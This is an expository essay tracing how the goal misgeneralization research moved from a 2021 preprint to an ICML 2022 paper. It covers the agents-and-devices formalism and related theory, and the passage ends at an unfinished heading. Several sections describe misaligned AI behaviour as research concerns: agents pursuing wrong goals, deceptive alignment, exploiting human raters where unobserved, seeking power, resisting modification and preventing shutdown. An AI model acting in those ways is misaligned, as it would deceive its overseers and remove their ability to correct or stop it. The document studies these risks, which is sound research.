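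They take three examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go program, plays at a high level even without its tree search. Its mechanical description is an enormous list of seemingly arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. This is a strong reason to take the intentional stance toward the network, although it only reacts to the current board position and would not count as an optimizer in the 2019 report's sense.

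To turn this into mathematics, let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. The device mixture is the probability of its actions for an observer who believes that it is some device but does not know which:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η_dev(d) · p_dev(τ | d)

Here d runs over all the devices under consideration, each of them a complete table of responses. The prior η_dev(d) is the weight the observer gives to device d before seeing anything, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that device d would act as the trajectory records. The agent mixture has the same form:

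p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η_agt(R) · p_agt(τ | R)

Now R runs over possible reward functions, or goals, and η_agt(R) is the prior weight of each. To calculate p_agt(τ | R), the observer must also assume something about how an agent with goal R behaves. Orseau and colleagues assume that it takes one of the best actions for R with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The number ε measures how often the agent slips. Since the observer doesn't know it, they average over all values from 0 to 1:

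p_agt(τ | R) = ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε

If the observer starts out considering agents and devices equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

p(agt | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

As an invented example, suppose a system with four possible moves takes ten steps, each the only best move toward the same one of four possible goals. Averaging (1 − ε)¹⁰ over ε gives 1/11, and that goal has a prior weight of 1/4, so the agent mixture gives the walk a probability of about 1/44. The device mixture starts with no information about the device's responses, so it gives the first move a probability of 1/4. If the system repeats that move in the same surroundings, the probabilities rise to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on, and the product after ten steps is 1/286. The agent mixture's probability is therefore 6.5 times as high. Turns would widen the gap, because the device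 mixture starts again at 1/4 in every new kind of surroundings, while a turn on the best route lowers the agent mixture's probability no more than a straight step would.

With 400 possible goals instead of four, and only one that fits, the agent mixture falls to about 1/4,400. The device description is then favored 15 to 1 for the same walk. A longer walk could reverse the result again, but over short walks the list of goals matters as much as the behavior.

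Orseau and colleagues tried the method in a small grid world with four colored balloons as the possible goals, moving a triangle around by hand. They report negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device mixture scored 18.01 and the agent mixture 37.48. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the device mixture scored 18.16 and the agent mixture 11.31. The agent mixture was also the better explanation of fairly clumsy movement, scoring 72.04 to the device mixture's 83.53 when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36.

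In one trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. An agent mixture with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, much worse than the device mixture's 64.49 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change along the way, the agent mixture scored 30.30. The triangle's path was the same, but its classification changed from device to agent because the observer considered a wider range of agents.

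If the set of devices is enlarged to include every computable program, weighted by length, it will include programs that calculate what an agent would do. Any agent can then be described as a device, with a fixed extra penalty for the length of such a program, so the advantage of the agent description can never exceed that penalty. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for computing time, which weakens this effect.

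Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. Two later papers in the same tradition are more radical. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) takes an "as-if" approach, studying what it means to treat a system as an agent, and includes thermostats even if they lack some important property of real agents. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. It questions whether methods that begin with a well-defined class of agents and another of non-agents can tell the two apart, even in principle. Orseau and colleagues begin with two such classes, so on the as-if view their result is about two sets of descriptions that they chose.

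### Definition 2.1 and the gridworld

Langosco and colleagues adopted agents and devices for the ICML paper, at the suggestion of David Krueger. Under their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

for the trajectories τ it produces there. Low reward means that the agent did not achieve the intended objective. The inequality means that its behavior still looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a set of fixed responses. If the reward is low and the inequality points the other way, the policy has failed to generalize its capabilities.

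The network may well be just a large collection of reflexes that happens to lead to the corner of every maze. Definition 2.1 still counts it as an agent if "go to the corner" is the simpler explanation of its behavior. The definition therefore does not depend on the claim that a trained network runs a search, which reviewers could not have checked in 2022.

The inequality doesn't require the best-fitting goal to differ from the intended one. An agent that kept trying to get a coin on an unreachable ledge would earn a low reward and look goal-directed, even though it had learned the intended goal. The preprint's informal definition excludes this case by requiring that the agent appear to optimize a different objective, R′ ≠ R. The problem did not arise in the CoinRun tests because the experimenters put the coins within reach.

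To check the definition, Langosco and colleagues calculated both mixtures in a 20-by-20 grid. Every square the agent could stand on was a possible goal, with equal prior weight. A device could respond only to the type of square in front of it, in the direction of its last move. The paper compares four types of trajectory, again using negative logarithms.

| Type | Path taken | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Published probability of an agent |
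|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained case | Shortest path to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual square, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random steps, unless they meet a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column follows from the two before it. For the capability failure, p_agt(τ) is e⁻⁷² and p_dev(τ) is e⁻⁶⁹, so

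p(agt | τ) = e⁻⁷² / (e⁻⁷² + e⁻⁶⁹) = 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 1 / 21.1 ≈ 0.047

The published figure is 0.0674. Rounding can explain the difference, since the paper gives 72 and 69 as whole numbers, and a gap of 2.63 instead of 3 would produce 0.0674. For goal misgeneralization, the gap is 15.9 in the other direction, so the odds in favor of an agent are e¹⁵·⁹ to 1, or about eight million to one.

The result for the capability failure is much less decisive, at about 14 to 1 in favor of the device mixture. Neither mixture predicts random steps well, but the device mixture does slightly better. Orseau and colleagues had found the same for a random walk of 100 steps, with scores of 141.64 for the device mixture and 144.11 for the agent mixture.

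According to the paper's appendix, the paths in the first two rows are both shortest paths from a random starting square to the usual goal square, and only the location of the intended goal differs. Because the paths have the same form, the reward is needed to distinguish success from goal misgeneralization. The inequality only separates competent from incompetent behavior.

The experimenters scripted all of these trajectories rather than taking them from a trained network, and designed the goal misgeneralization paths to match what the maze agents had done. The gridworld results show that the formula sorts clear cases as intended, but they do not measure the CoinRun or maze agents. For those agents, the evidence is still that anyone watching can see them skillfully reach the wrong place.

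Langosco and colleagues write that the definition is hard to use in practice because it is generally difficult to choose a useful prior over objectives, and because the computation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. In a gridworld, the squares are a natural list of goals. In CoinRun, the list might include the coin, the end wall, moving right and avoiding enemies, and it is not obvious how much weight to give each. An observer would also have to work out the best action for each goal on every screen the agent encounters. Langosco and colleagues also note that some systems, such as a group of interacting agents, do not fit naturally into either category.

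The definition may still have mattered to the paper's reception, because it gave reviewers who asked what "goal" meant a formula and a worked example. This is a guess, and reviewers could just as well have complained because the main experiments did not use the formula.

### The critic and the permeable wall

Definition 2.1 treats the agent as a single system with a single pattern of behavior, but the CoinRun agent has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that forecasts reward. Both use the same image-processing network and learned from the same levels, so one might expect them to have picked up the same proxy.

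Langosco and colleagues tested the critic with 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. A critic that had learned what the reward depends on should give a higher estimate when a coin is within reach. Instead, the tested critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

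Langosco and colleagues also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the critic's estimate. In these maps, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The maps are weaker evidence because even the direction of an effect is often hard to interpret. For example, a dangerous buzzsaw sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. They concluded from the maps only that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

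Next, to separate "move right" from "move to the wall", they let the agent walk through the end wall. If the actor had learned to go where the critic's estimate is highest, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. It reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. In the episode shown in the paper, the critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually is in training, while the actor kept moving right.

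The two results are compatible because the critic has no influence on the moves after training. During training, it affects the actor by setting the expectation that an action has to beat. Moving right almost always brought the end of the level closer, so the actor could do well by learning to move right. It could not learn to stop at the wall because no training level had anything beyond it. Langosco and colleagues call the outcome a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

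The critic forecasts reward, and in training the end of the level always meant that a reward was coming, so it would be misleading to say that the critic wants to be at the wall. The mismatch means that correcting the critic would not necessarily correct the behavior, because even a critic that had learned the true value of every situation might be paired with an actor that had learned something else.

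These tests make it harder to say that the agent learned a single goal. The preprint had described the proxy as reaching the far right end of the level. That description fit everything the agent did until somebody removed the obstacle at the end, after which "move right" fit better. The comparison with an invisible coin had already shown that coins had some effect on the actor's path but no discernible effect on the critic. A behavioral objective summarizes what the agent does in the situations tried so far, and another test may require a different summary. Later researchers looked inside the maze agent's network for the parts that steer it.

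None of this undermines the basic finding, because "move right" and "move to the wall" both differ from "get the coin". But it does count against picturing the agent as a competent machine with one objective written into it, as the 2019 report's concept of a mesa-objective suggests.

### The objection that goals and competence cannot be separated

An informal version of the distinction between the two failures predates the experiments. In *2-D Robustness* (2019), Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 report on mesa-optimization, proposed measuring how well a system copes with new situations along two axes, one for its capabilities and one for its alignment with the intended objective. He noted that more robust capabilities are not always an improvement, because if a system has the wrong objective, people might prefer that it become completely confused. He acknowledged that there was no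 obvious way yet to define the two axes in terms of measurable quantities.

A theorem suggests that behavior alone can never determine an agent's goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (NeurIPS 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann consider machines that try to infer what people want from what they do. They represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), and tries to recover both p and R from it.

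The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π no matter what reward it receives. Any goal is therefore consistent with any behavior, as long as the observer assumes the agent is incompetent in a suitable way. Observing more behavior doesn't help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows the entire policy.

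For CoinRun, this means the same button presses have at least two explanations. The agent may plan competently and have the right end of the level as its goal, which would be goal misgeneralization. Or its goal may be the coin, but a defect in its planner makes it run right wherever the coin is, which would be a capability failure. Testing more levels cannot decide between these explanations, because both predict the same behavior on every level.

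The second explanation seems contrived, so it is natural to prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't solve the problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of planner and reward yields the policy once the planner is applied to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because each needs only a few instructions on top of the policy:

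- a planner that always follows π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does
- a planner that grabs the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing whatever π does

In general, as in the third pair, reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. Simplicity therefore cannot even distinguish a person who competently pursues something from one who hates it and is perfectly incompetent at avoiding it.

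The weakest part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is their conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Their support for it is qualitative: they point to the many biases that a realistic description of human planning would have to include. The shortest program for a person's behavior might still combine a reasonable planner with a reasonable reward. In that case the absurd pairs would be no simpler than the reasonable pair, though the reversed pair would still be about as simple.

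They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behavior, which observation cannot provide. *Agents and devices* assumes that an agent with goal R usually takes the best action for R and that its mistakes have no pattern. Under that assumption, an agent that repeatedly runs away from a coin is very unlikely to be seeking it. The mixture still gives the reversed planner a small weight, because at ε = 1 the agent always avoids the best action. But when only one of four possible moves is best, this explanation spreads its probability over the other three at every step, so it soon becomes much less probable than competing explanations.

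The assumption works less well for mistakes that have a pattern. Suppose the CoinRun agent could recognize a coin only when standing next to a wall. One could reasonably call that poor perception instead of a wrong goal, yet Definition 2.1 would classify the resulting behavior as goal misgeneralization. Agents trained with some randomly placed coins show that the network can learn to find them, but this does not prove that the original agent could recognize one. Better evidence is that the original agent missed the coin less often than it would have if it could not see coins at all.

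Commenters on *2-D Robustness* disagreed about how much the theorem matters. One asked why anyone should prefer two axes to one if a policy has no unique division into a planner and a reward. Another replied that the theorem rules out only the naive method, which uses no additional assumptions, and that observers usually have other information. People can often tell whether someone failed through incompetence or because they had different aims. Researchers can also run experiments, such as training a model a little further to see what changes. The same commenter gave the example of robots that plan by searching and do badly in new surroundings because the search is too hard. Such a robot has a hand-written reward, so there is no doubt about what the planner was trying to maximize.

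The robot example is persuasive for robots of that kind, but it doesn't transfer to the game agents, whose networks have no separate planner that takes a reward function as input. In a comment on Mikulik's post, William_S proposed a test that would apply to them. It infers a reward function from the system's behavior in the new situations, trains a fresh system on that reward, and counts the training steps the fresh system needs to do as well as the original. A large number would indicate that the original was pursuing the inferred goal skillfully. This gives the capability axis a unit, training steps, but inferring the reward from behavior still requires an assumption about rationality.

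The commenter who defended the two axes also argued that they are useful in practice, because capability failures seem more benign and may disappear as models get larger, while a wrong objective could become more harmful. If so, even a rough classification would help researchers decide which failures to work on. The game experiments do not test whether model size has these effects, since they all used the same network architecture.

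## What changed between the 2021 preprint and the ICML 2022 paper

Between the preprint in May 2021 and the ICML paper in July 2022, the researchers added the formal definition, renamed the failure, brought in two collaborators and ran new experiments. They had called the 2019 report on mesa-optimization their main inspiration in the preprint, but gave it a paragraph of related work in the ICML paper. Any of these changes might have helped the paper get accepted, but only if the researchers made it before the reviewers read the paper, and they added some of the published material after that.

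### From a workshop to the main conference

Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey posted the preprint on arXiv in May 2021. The following month they presented it on the AI Alignment Forum, where they called the problem "objective robustness/inner alignment" and acknowledged that the results might already seem obvious to many readers. They hoped their agents would draw attention to inner alignment, as OpenAI's CoastRunners agent had done for outer alignment. That agent played a boat-racing game and learned to circle a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race.

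The ICML website has a 2021 entry for the paper by Koch and colleagues, but it lists only Langosco and Sharkey as authors and doesn't show which part of the conference the paper belonged to. It was a workshop paper, listed with all five authors as number 55 of the 108 accepted papers for ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* workshop, held on July 23, 2021. The workshop dealt largely with systems that encounter data from outside their training distribution. One example in its announcement is a network for reading handwritten digits that assigns high confidence to pictures of cats.

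Most of the other papers had little to do with agents or goals. Nineteen of the 108 titles contain "out-of-distribution" or its abbreviation, and five refer to reinforcement learning. Langosco had a second paper on the list, *Neural Variational Gradient Descent*, written with two researchers from outside the project.

Before David Krueger joined them, the researchers began their 2021 workshop abstract by describing objective robustness failures as a type of out-of-distribution robustness failure in reinforcement learning. The ICML abstract begins with the same sentence, with the new term "goal misgeneralization." So in the summer of 2021, the researchers were already presenting the work as inner alignment to one audience and as robustness to another.

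There is no known record of a rejected submission between the workshop and ICML 2022. There may still have been one, because authors rarely publicize rejections and some conferences keep their reviews private. Without a known rejection, it is harder to tell whether the revisions affected ICML's decision. If a conference had rejected the preprint before ICML accepted the revised version, the changes would plausibly explain the different outcomes. But the only known decision on the earlier version is the workshop's acceptance, probably under a lighter standard, so the 2021 text might also have been good enough for the main conference.

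The paper's earlier appearances did not disqualify it from ICML. The conference allowed submissions that authors had already posted as a technical report or presented at a workshop without proceedings, and the workshop's organizers noted that their list was not a proceedings.

In July 2022 Langosco and colleagues gave both a poster and a spotlight presentation at ICML. A spotlight was the ordinary form of acceptance that year, so the label is no evidence that the reviewers were especially enthusiastic. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2022 Venue Overview* lists 5,630 submissions and 1,233 acceptances (22%), of which 1,115 were spotlights and 118 were orals.

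### The new name

The ICML paper replaced the term "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization." The old term was awkward because "objective" in machine learning usually means the function that training optimizes, so a reader could think the reward was wrong. The experiments show a failure that occurs even when the reward is right, and the new term makes it clearer that the fault is in what the agent learned.

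In a later revision of the paper, the researchers explained that they changed the term so that readers would not mistake the failure for reward misspecification, and because they saw no use in having two names for the same failure. They credited the new term to Rohin Shah, whose paper on goal misgeneralization came out in October 2022.

The reviewers almost certainly saw the paper under its new title, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, because ICML told authors not to change their titles after the abstract deadline of January 20, 2022.

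Langosco and colleagues did not replace the old name, "objective robustness", thoroughly. They write that a certain training method might "increase goal misgeneralization" when they clearly mean reduce it. The sentence makes sense if it originally ended with "objective robustness". They also write that goal misgeneralization "may still fail" when the reward is correct, which makes sense only for objective robustness. The legend of the main CoinRun chart still includes a "fully objective nonrobust" baseline, and the caption about the permeable wall contains the phrase "objective failures".

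These slips help to date the text. A passage that contains the old name, or that makes sense only with the old name in mind, was probably drafted before the researchers settled on the new title. If so, it existed by January 20, and the reviewers probably read it. This isn't conclusive, since the researchers could have changed the title first and kept using the old name in their drafts.

### Mesa-optimization and the vocabulary of robustness

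The ICML paper has a separate paragraph on mesa-optimization near the end. Langosco and colleagues trace discussion of related concerns back to at least 2016, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano were writing about them outside academic venues. They list some earlier names for mesa-optimization, including "optimization daemons" and "subsystem reasoning", and state that their own work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization".

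Besides the point that either can occur without the other, they give two reasons for separating mesa-optimization from goal misgeneralization. First, a model that runs its own search might have the right objective but pursue it by unacceptable means. For example, a system built to make accurate predictions might make self-fulfilling prophecies. Second, mesa-optimization might lead to deception or power-seeking in the situations the model trained on, whereas goal misgeneralization by definition appears only after a distribution shift.

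The separation is less sharp in a footnote to the later revision, where the researchers write that goal misgeneralization may be the same thing as misaligned mesa-optimization if mesa-optimization is defined broadly enough. They explain that they chose a different term to stress the connection with out-of-distribution generalization and to avoid relying on any notion of optimization. This is the clearest statement of their motive, and it supports the view that they deliberately connected the subject to a problem machine learning researchers already studied. But the footnote is missing from the proceedings text, so reviewers probably didn't see it.

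The accepted paper still clearly draws on the 2019 report. Langosco and colleagues cite the report in the introduction and credit it, along with Mikulik's Alignment Forum post on two-dimensional robustness, with perhaps being the first to distinguish explicitly between the two kinds of failure. They also credit Hubinger with the idea for the maze and thank him for his guidance.

The ICML paper's related work section opens with robustness, which it covers at greater length than the preprint did. Langosco and colleagues list three reasons why test data can differ from training data: the training data may never have represented the real situation, the situation may have changed, or someone may have tampered with the test inputs. They connect their results to work on shortcuts and spurious correlations, such as the link between cows and grassy backgrounds in images. They also draw on research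 into underspecification, and say that practitioners may have to supply more information to resolve this kind of ambiguity, which they also see in CoinRun.

This literature also included a possible remedy, invariant prediction, which trains a model in several environments and favors features whose relation to the right answer is the same in all of them. In CoinRun, this could favor the coin over the end wall if the coin's position varied between environments. Langosco and colleagues cite two papers on the method, one with Krueger as first author. Their sentence about this remedy is the one that contains "increase goal misgeneralization", so it was probably in the submission.

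Goal misgeneralization can also be compared with inverse reinforcement learning, where several reward functions can fit the same behavior. Some differ only in representation. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Others call for different behavior, but only in situations the observer has not seen. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization can arise in the same way, when the agent's behavioral objective and the intended one call for different behavior only in situations the agent first meets after training.

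The keywords on ICML's poster page for Langosco and colleagues' paper also lean toward established fields. They include robustness, deep reinforcement learning, inverse reinforcement learning and several catch-all categories. Safety appears only at the end of "Fairness, Equity, Justice and Safety", and alignment does not appear. However, the keywords look like choices from a fixed list, so ICML may not have offered alignment as a category.

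The vocabulary may have influenced who reviewed the paper. ICML helped assign submissions with the Toronto Paper Matching System, which compares a submission's text with reviewers' own publications. A paper about robustness and spurious correlations would tend to go to reviewers who had written about those topics, while few reviewers would have been a close match for a paper about mesa-objectives. ICML has not published the assignments, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

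### The passage on AGI safety

The accepted paper discusses catastrophe more openly than the main text of the preprint, which one would not expect if reviewers disliked the topic. In the introduction, Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization is especially concerning for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. They describe AGI safety as the task of keeping advanced systems safe even though those systems are capable enough to escape human control. They add that systems that competently pursue the wrong goal may seek power and deceive their operators, because doing so helps achieve that goal. With highly advanced systems, they write, this could lead to human disempowerment, for example if a system prevents its operators from shutting it down.

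The abstract, by contrast, says less about danger in 2022 than in 2021. In the 2021 version, Koch and colleagues included a sentence about how the risks differ from those of ordinary robustness problems, since the agents use their capabilities to pursue the wrong objective. The 2022 abstract omits this sentence. It gives the example of an agent that avoids obstacles but goes to the wrong place, and adds that earlier work had mostly studied agents that fail to do anything sensible.

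The text doesn't show when the researchers wrote the passage on AGI. They could have added it after acceptance, since a few sentences of motivation hardly alter a paper's content. In that case, its publication at ICML is weak evidence of how reviewers would have reacted to it. If the passage was in the submission, the reviewers accepted a paper that openly discusses AI systems escaping human control.

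Even if the reviewers read the passage, they didn't need to agree with it. None of the experimental results depend on it, and its claims about advanced systems are hedged with "may" and "could". A reviewer who found human disempowerment far-fetched could still accept that the agent ran past the coin. That reviewer would have had more trouble with the 2019 report, where deceptive alignment is one of the main subjects and is supported by argument alone. The passage is evidence that the paper didn't succeed by hiding its motivation, but reviewers may have tolerated the motivation because they could ignore it.

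### The contributions of Krueger and Orseau

According to the contributions statement in the ICML paper, Krueger became involved after the original preprint, proposed the agents-and-devices definition and the experiment with the varied cheese region, and made major contributions to the writing and presentation. He must have joined by January 20, 2022, because ICML allowed no changes to the list of authors after that date.

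Langosco replaced Koch as first author in the ICML paper, although a note gives Langosco, Koch and Sharkey equal credit. James Le, one of the preprint's five authors, is no longer listed, and the paper gives no explanation. Langosco and Krueger both gave the University of Cambridge as their affiliation.

Krueger had experience with academic publishing, and the paper changed considerably after he joined, so his arrival may help explain its success. Review was double-blind, so his name could have impressed only a reviewer who recognized the work. Any other influence he had on the decision must have come through the text.

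The contributions statement supports a large influence of that kind, but it also lists Koch, Langosco and Sharkey as writers and does not specify who wrote which parts. The longer discussion of robustness fits Krueger's research, but the other researchers had taken their work to a robustness workshop without him, so he strengthened a framing they had already chosen.

Laurent Orseau, the first author of *Agents and Devices*, ran the gridworld test, following a specification by Langosco and Krueger. Langosco and colleagues could not name him as an author in the proceedings because, they wrote, he "joined and contributed after the ICML deadline for author inclusion". They thanked him there and wrote that his contributions were worthy of authorship. The slides for their conference talk list him as an author, as does the later revision.

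The talk also shows how prominent the definition had become by July 2022. One slide presents the agent and device mixtures under the heading "Formalization", and the conclusion describes a policy that misgeneralizes "despite being capable and goal-directed". The slides do not mention mesa-optimization.

### What the reviewers could have read

Authors had to submit the full paper by January 27, 2022, a week after the deadline for abstracts and author lists. ICML's *Dates and Deadlines* page gives March 11 as the date for notifying authors of first-phase rejections. From April 6 to 11, the remaining authors could read their reviews and submit a one-page reply, but they could not upload a revised paper. After acceptance, they had one extra page and could improve the paper as long as its content stayed essentially the same.

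The main text in the ICML proceedings runs onto a ninth page, whereas ICML automatically rejected submissions with more than eight pages of main text. Part of the ninth page is taken up by the contributions statement and the acknowledgments, which did not belong in an anonymous submission. The rest contains the comparison with inverse reinforcement learning and the closing discussion. After the reviews, the researchers must have written new material, moved some up from the appendix or loosened the layout.

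The gridworld test is the most likely addition. Orseau joined after January 20, so the researchers could have included his results in the submission only if he produced them within a week. They might also have put his results in the appendix, but ICML let reviewers decide whether to read appendices.

The definition may have been added late, judging by the different versions of the abstract. In the PDF's abstract, Langosco and colleagues write that they "formalize this distinction" between capability and goal generalization. The abstracts on the official proceedings page and on ICML's poster and spotlight pages lack this statement. These pages probably took their text from the submission system. If so, the researchers did not present the definition as a main contribution when they submitted the paper. The passages that set out the definition and the gridworld test also don't use the old vocabulary,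 which fits with a later date.

The reviewers may still have seen the definition. Krueger was on the team by January 20 and could have written it into the submission before anyone tested it. Or perhaps a reviewer asked what "goal" meant and the researchers promised a formal answer in their one-page reply, so the definition helped the paper without being in the version under review. No public document confirms either possibility, and the dates make the definition a weaker explanation for the acceptance than its place in the finished paper suggests.

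| Feature of the ICML paper | Evidence about its date | Did reviewers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness framing in the abstract | Already in the 2021 workshop abstract | Almost certainly |
| The name "goal misgeneralization" | Titles were final on January 20, 2022 | Almost certainly |
| Discussion of invariant prediction | Traces of the old name | Probably |
| Cheese placed within a region | Krueger suggested it after the preprint | Unknown |
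| Statement that the work does not address mesa-optimization | None | Unknown |
| Passage on AGI safety and disempowerment | None | Unknown |
| Formal definition | Not in the abstract on ICML's web pages | Doubtful |
| Gridworld test | Orseau joined after January 20, 2022 | Only if he ran it within a week |
| Note about the preprint's different terminology | Submissions could not refer to a public version with authors' names | No, if the researchers followed the rules |

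Of the changes made since the preprint, the new name is the only one that reviewers almost certainly saw. It made the paper easier to understand, but it would not have persuaded reviewers who found the experiments unconvincing. The central CoinRun result was already in the preprint.

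## How other papers with the same worry fared at conferences

The goal misgeneralization experiments have no known rejection to compare with their acceptance, so the next best evidence is how conferences treated similar papers. Other researchers raised similar worries in other forms, including a position paper, a second collection of examples and a set of theorems. Conferences accepted some of this work, and ICML rejected one paper for a reason its first author made public.

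### Whether a conference ever considered the 2019 report

*Risks from Learned Optimization* did not appear at a conference, but there is no known record that Hubinger and colleagues submitted it to one, so it was not necessarily rejected.

The available evidence suggests that they were writing for a different audience. MIRI, the institute that supported the report, announced it in *New paper* (2019) without mentioning a conference. The announcement quotes the authors' hope of starting a discussion about how best to structure machine learning systems. This is weak evidence, since researchers often announce a preprint before they submit it anywhere.

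In February 2021 Hubinger discussed the report on AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan's podcast about AI alignment research. Asked how listeners could follow his work, he said that basically all of it was on the Alignment Forum. This was not unusual among alignment researchers. One wrote under the forum post *Publish or perish* that he had produced no peer-reviewed alignment papers in two years of full-time work and had no immediate plans to produce any, and that the decision was not even close. When a researcher sees publication this way, the lack of a conference paper is not evidence of what reviewers would have thought.

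Reviewers would still have had plenty to question. Filan pointed out on AXRP that the report had very few proofs and no experiments, not even on MNIST, the handwritten digits researchers use for the simplest tests. When he asked how confident readers should be, Hubinger said it varied by argument. He was fairly confident that trained models would come to use search and learn simple, fast proxies. He was unsure that a model would have the single coherent objective and search process that the report's description of a mesa-optimizer suggests. He thought deception was likely, but nobody had an example of it.

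Filan also suggested that behavior might be easier to reason about than internal workings, because training selects on behavior and researchers knew little about the inside of networks. Hubinger agreed with both points, but he wanted to predict which goal training would produce when several goals fit the training data, as in his maze with the green arrow. That depends on inductive biases, and working out what they favor requires knowing what each model looks like inside and how simple it is.

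This is a good reason for an internal definition if the aim is prediction. Langosco and colleagues didn't need one because they were only trying to show that an agent could competently pursue the wrong goal, not to predict which goal it would learn.

Hubinger told Filan that, in one sense, the field had not yet begun to observe the problem. Researchers had seen machine learning systems fail, but could not tell whether a failing system contained an optimizer with an objective. He thought they had to theorize anyway, because a model that was good at deception might show no sign of it until it was too late to correct. Three months after the interview, Koch and colleagues posted their preprint, which showed agents pursuing the wrong goal but did not show that the agents contained an optimizer.

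### The argument of Ngo, Chan and Mindermann

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) is a better test of how conferences treat this kind of argument. It is a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting new results, and it centers on misaligned learned goals. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, first posted the argument on LessWrong in 2022. He and his co-authors thought earlier writers had mostly described the danger abstractly, or had discussed deep learning informally with little reference to its literature.

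They imagine an AGI built with the methods behind current chatbots. A network first learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. It then goes through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the network toward outputs that the second model rates highly.

Training on human ratings can go wrong because people reward what looks good to them. In one experiment that Ngo and his co-authors cite, human raters were training a simulated claw to grab a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grabbing. A more capable model could behave well most of the time and exploit the ratings only where it predicted that nobody would notice, if it had what they call situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about itself, its training and its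 supervisors. Penalizing the cheating that people catch would then partly train the model to cheat undetected.

The next step concerns goals. In the text published at ICLR, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) credit a policy with an internally represented goal if it meets three conditions:

- It has internal representations of outcomes that its behavior could influence.
- It has internal representations of which plans would lead to which outcomes.
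- It consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will lead to some favored set of outcomes.

This is a claim about the inside of the network, as in the 2019 report. It is less demanding than the definition of a mesa-optimizer, because the network may represent outcomes and plans implicitly, spread across its weights. The paper cites studies of other systems as evidence that networks have some of what this requires. One found individual neurons in an agent playing Capture the Flag that respond when somebody takes the agent's flag. Another found that the chess program AlphaZero had learned human concepts such as king safety. The paper calls it an open question how far existing policies plan this way.

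"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" predicts that training will reinforce whichever goals go together with reward most consistently, and these may not be the intended ones. If raters share a false belief, a policy can earn more reward by convincing them than by telling the truth. A policy may also come to value the recorded reward itself. Or a goal such as acquiring resources may happen to accompany success on many different tasks. For this last case, the paper cites goal misgeneralization as evidence from real agents, using the Keys and Chests experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which was accepted at ICML in 2022.

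They also offer a reason to separate the two kinds of failure that the games only hint at. Suppose an agent plans with two learned parts. One predicts the next state from the current state and the action,

p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

and the other predicts the reward that a state brings, p(r_t | s_t). Improving the first part should reduce incompetent behavior. But if the second part is systematically wrong, the same improvement makes the agent better at reaching the wrong states. A remedy for one failure can therefore aggravate the other.

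The last step is that a model with almost any ambitious goal has a reason to seek power, because money, allies and protection against being modified make many different goals easier to achieve. In their main text, Ngo and colleagues also discuss deceptive alignment, the idea from the 2019 report. They add that a deceptively aligned model has another reason to score well in training, because supervisors are more likely to deploy a model they trust.

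The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the learned goals will be broad enough to make seizing power worthwhile. One of their examples is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French. Another is people, who evolved to want the approval of a small group and now sometimes seek the approval of millions. The French example shows a goal extending to another language, which is very different from becoming more ambitious. The human example is more relevant, but many people never seek approval on that scale, and humans are only one species. An assistant with a narrow goal, such as keeping one office's calendar in order, could use some resources, but not many.

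### Rejection at ICML and acceptance at ICLR

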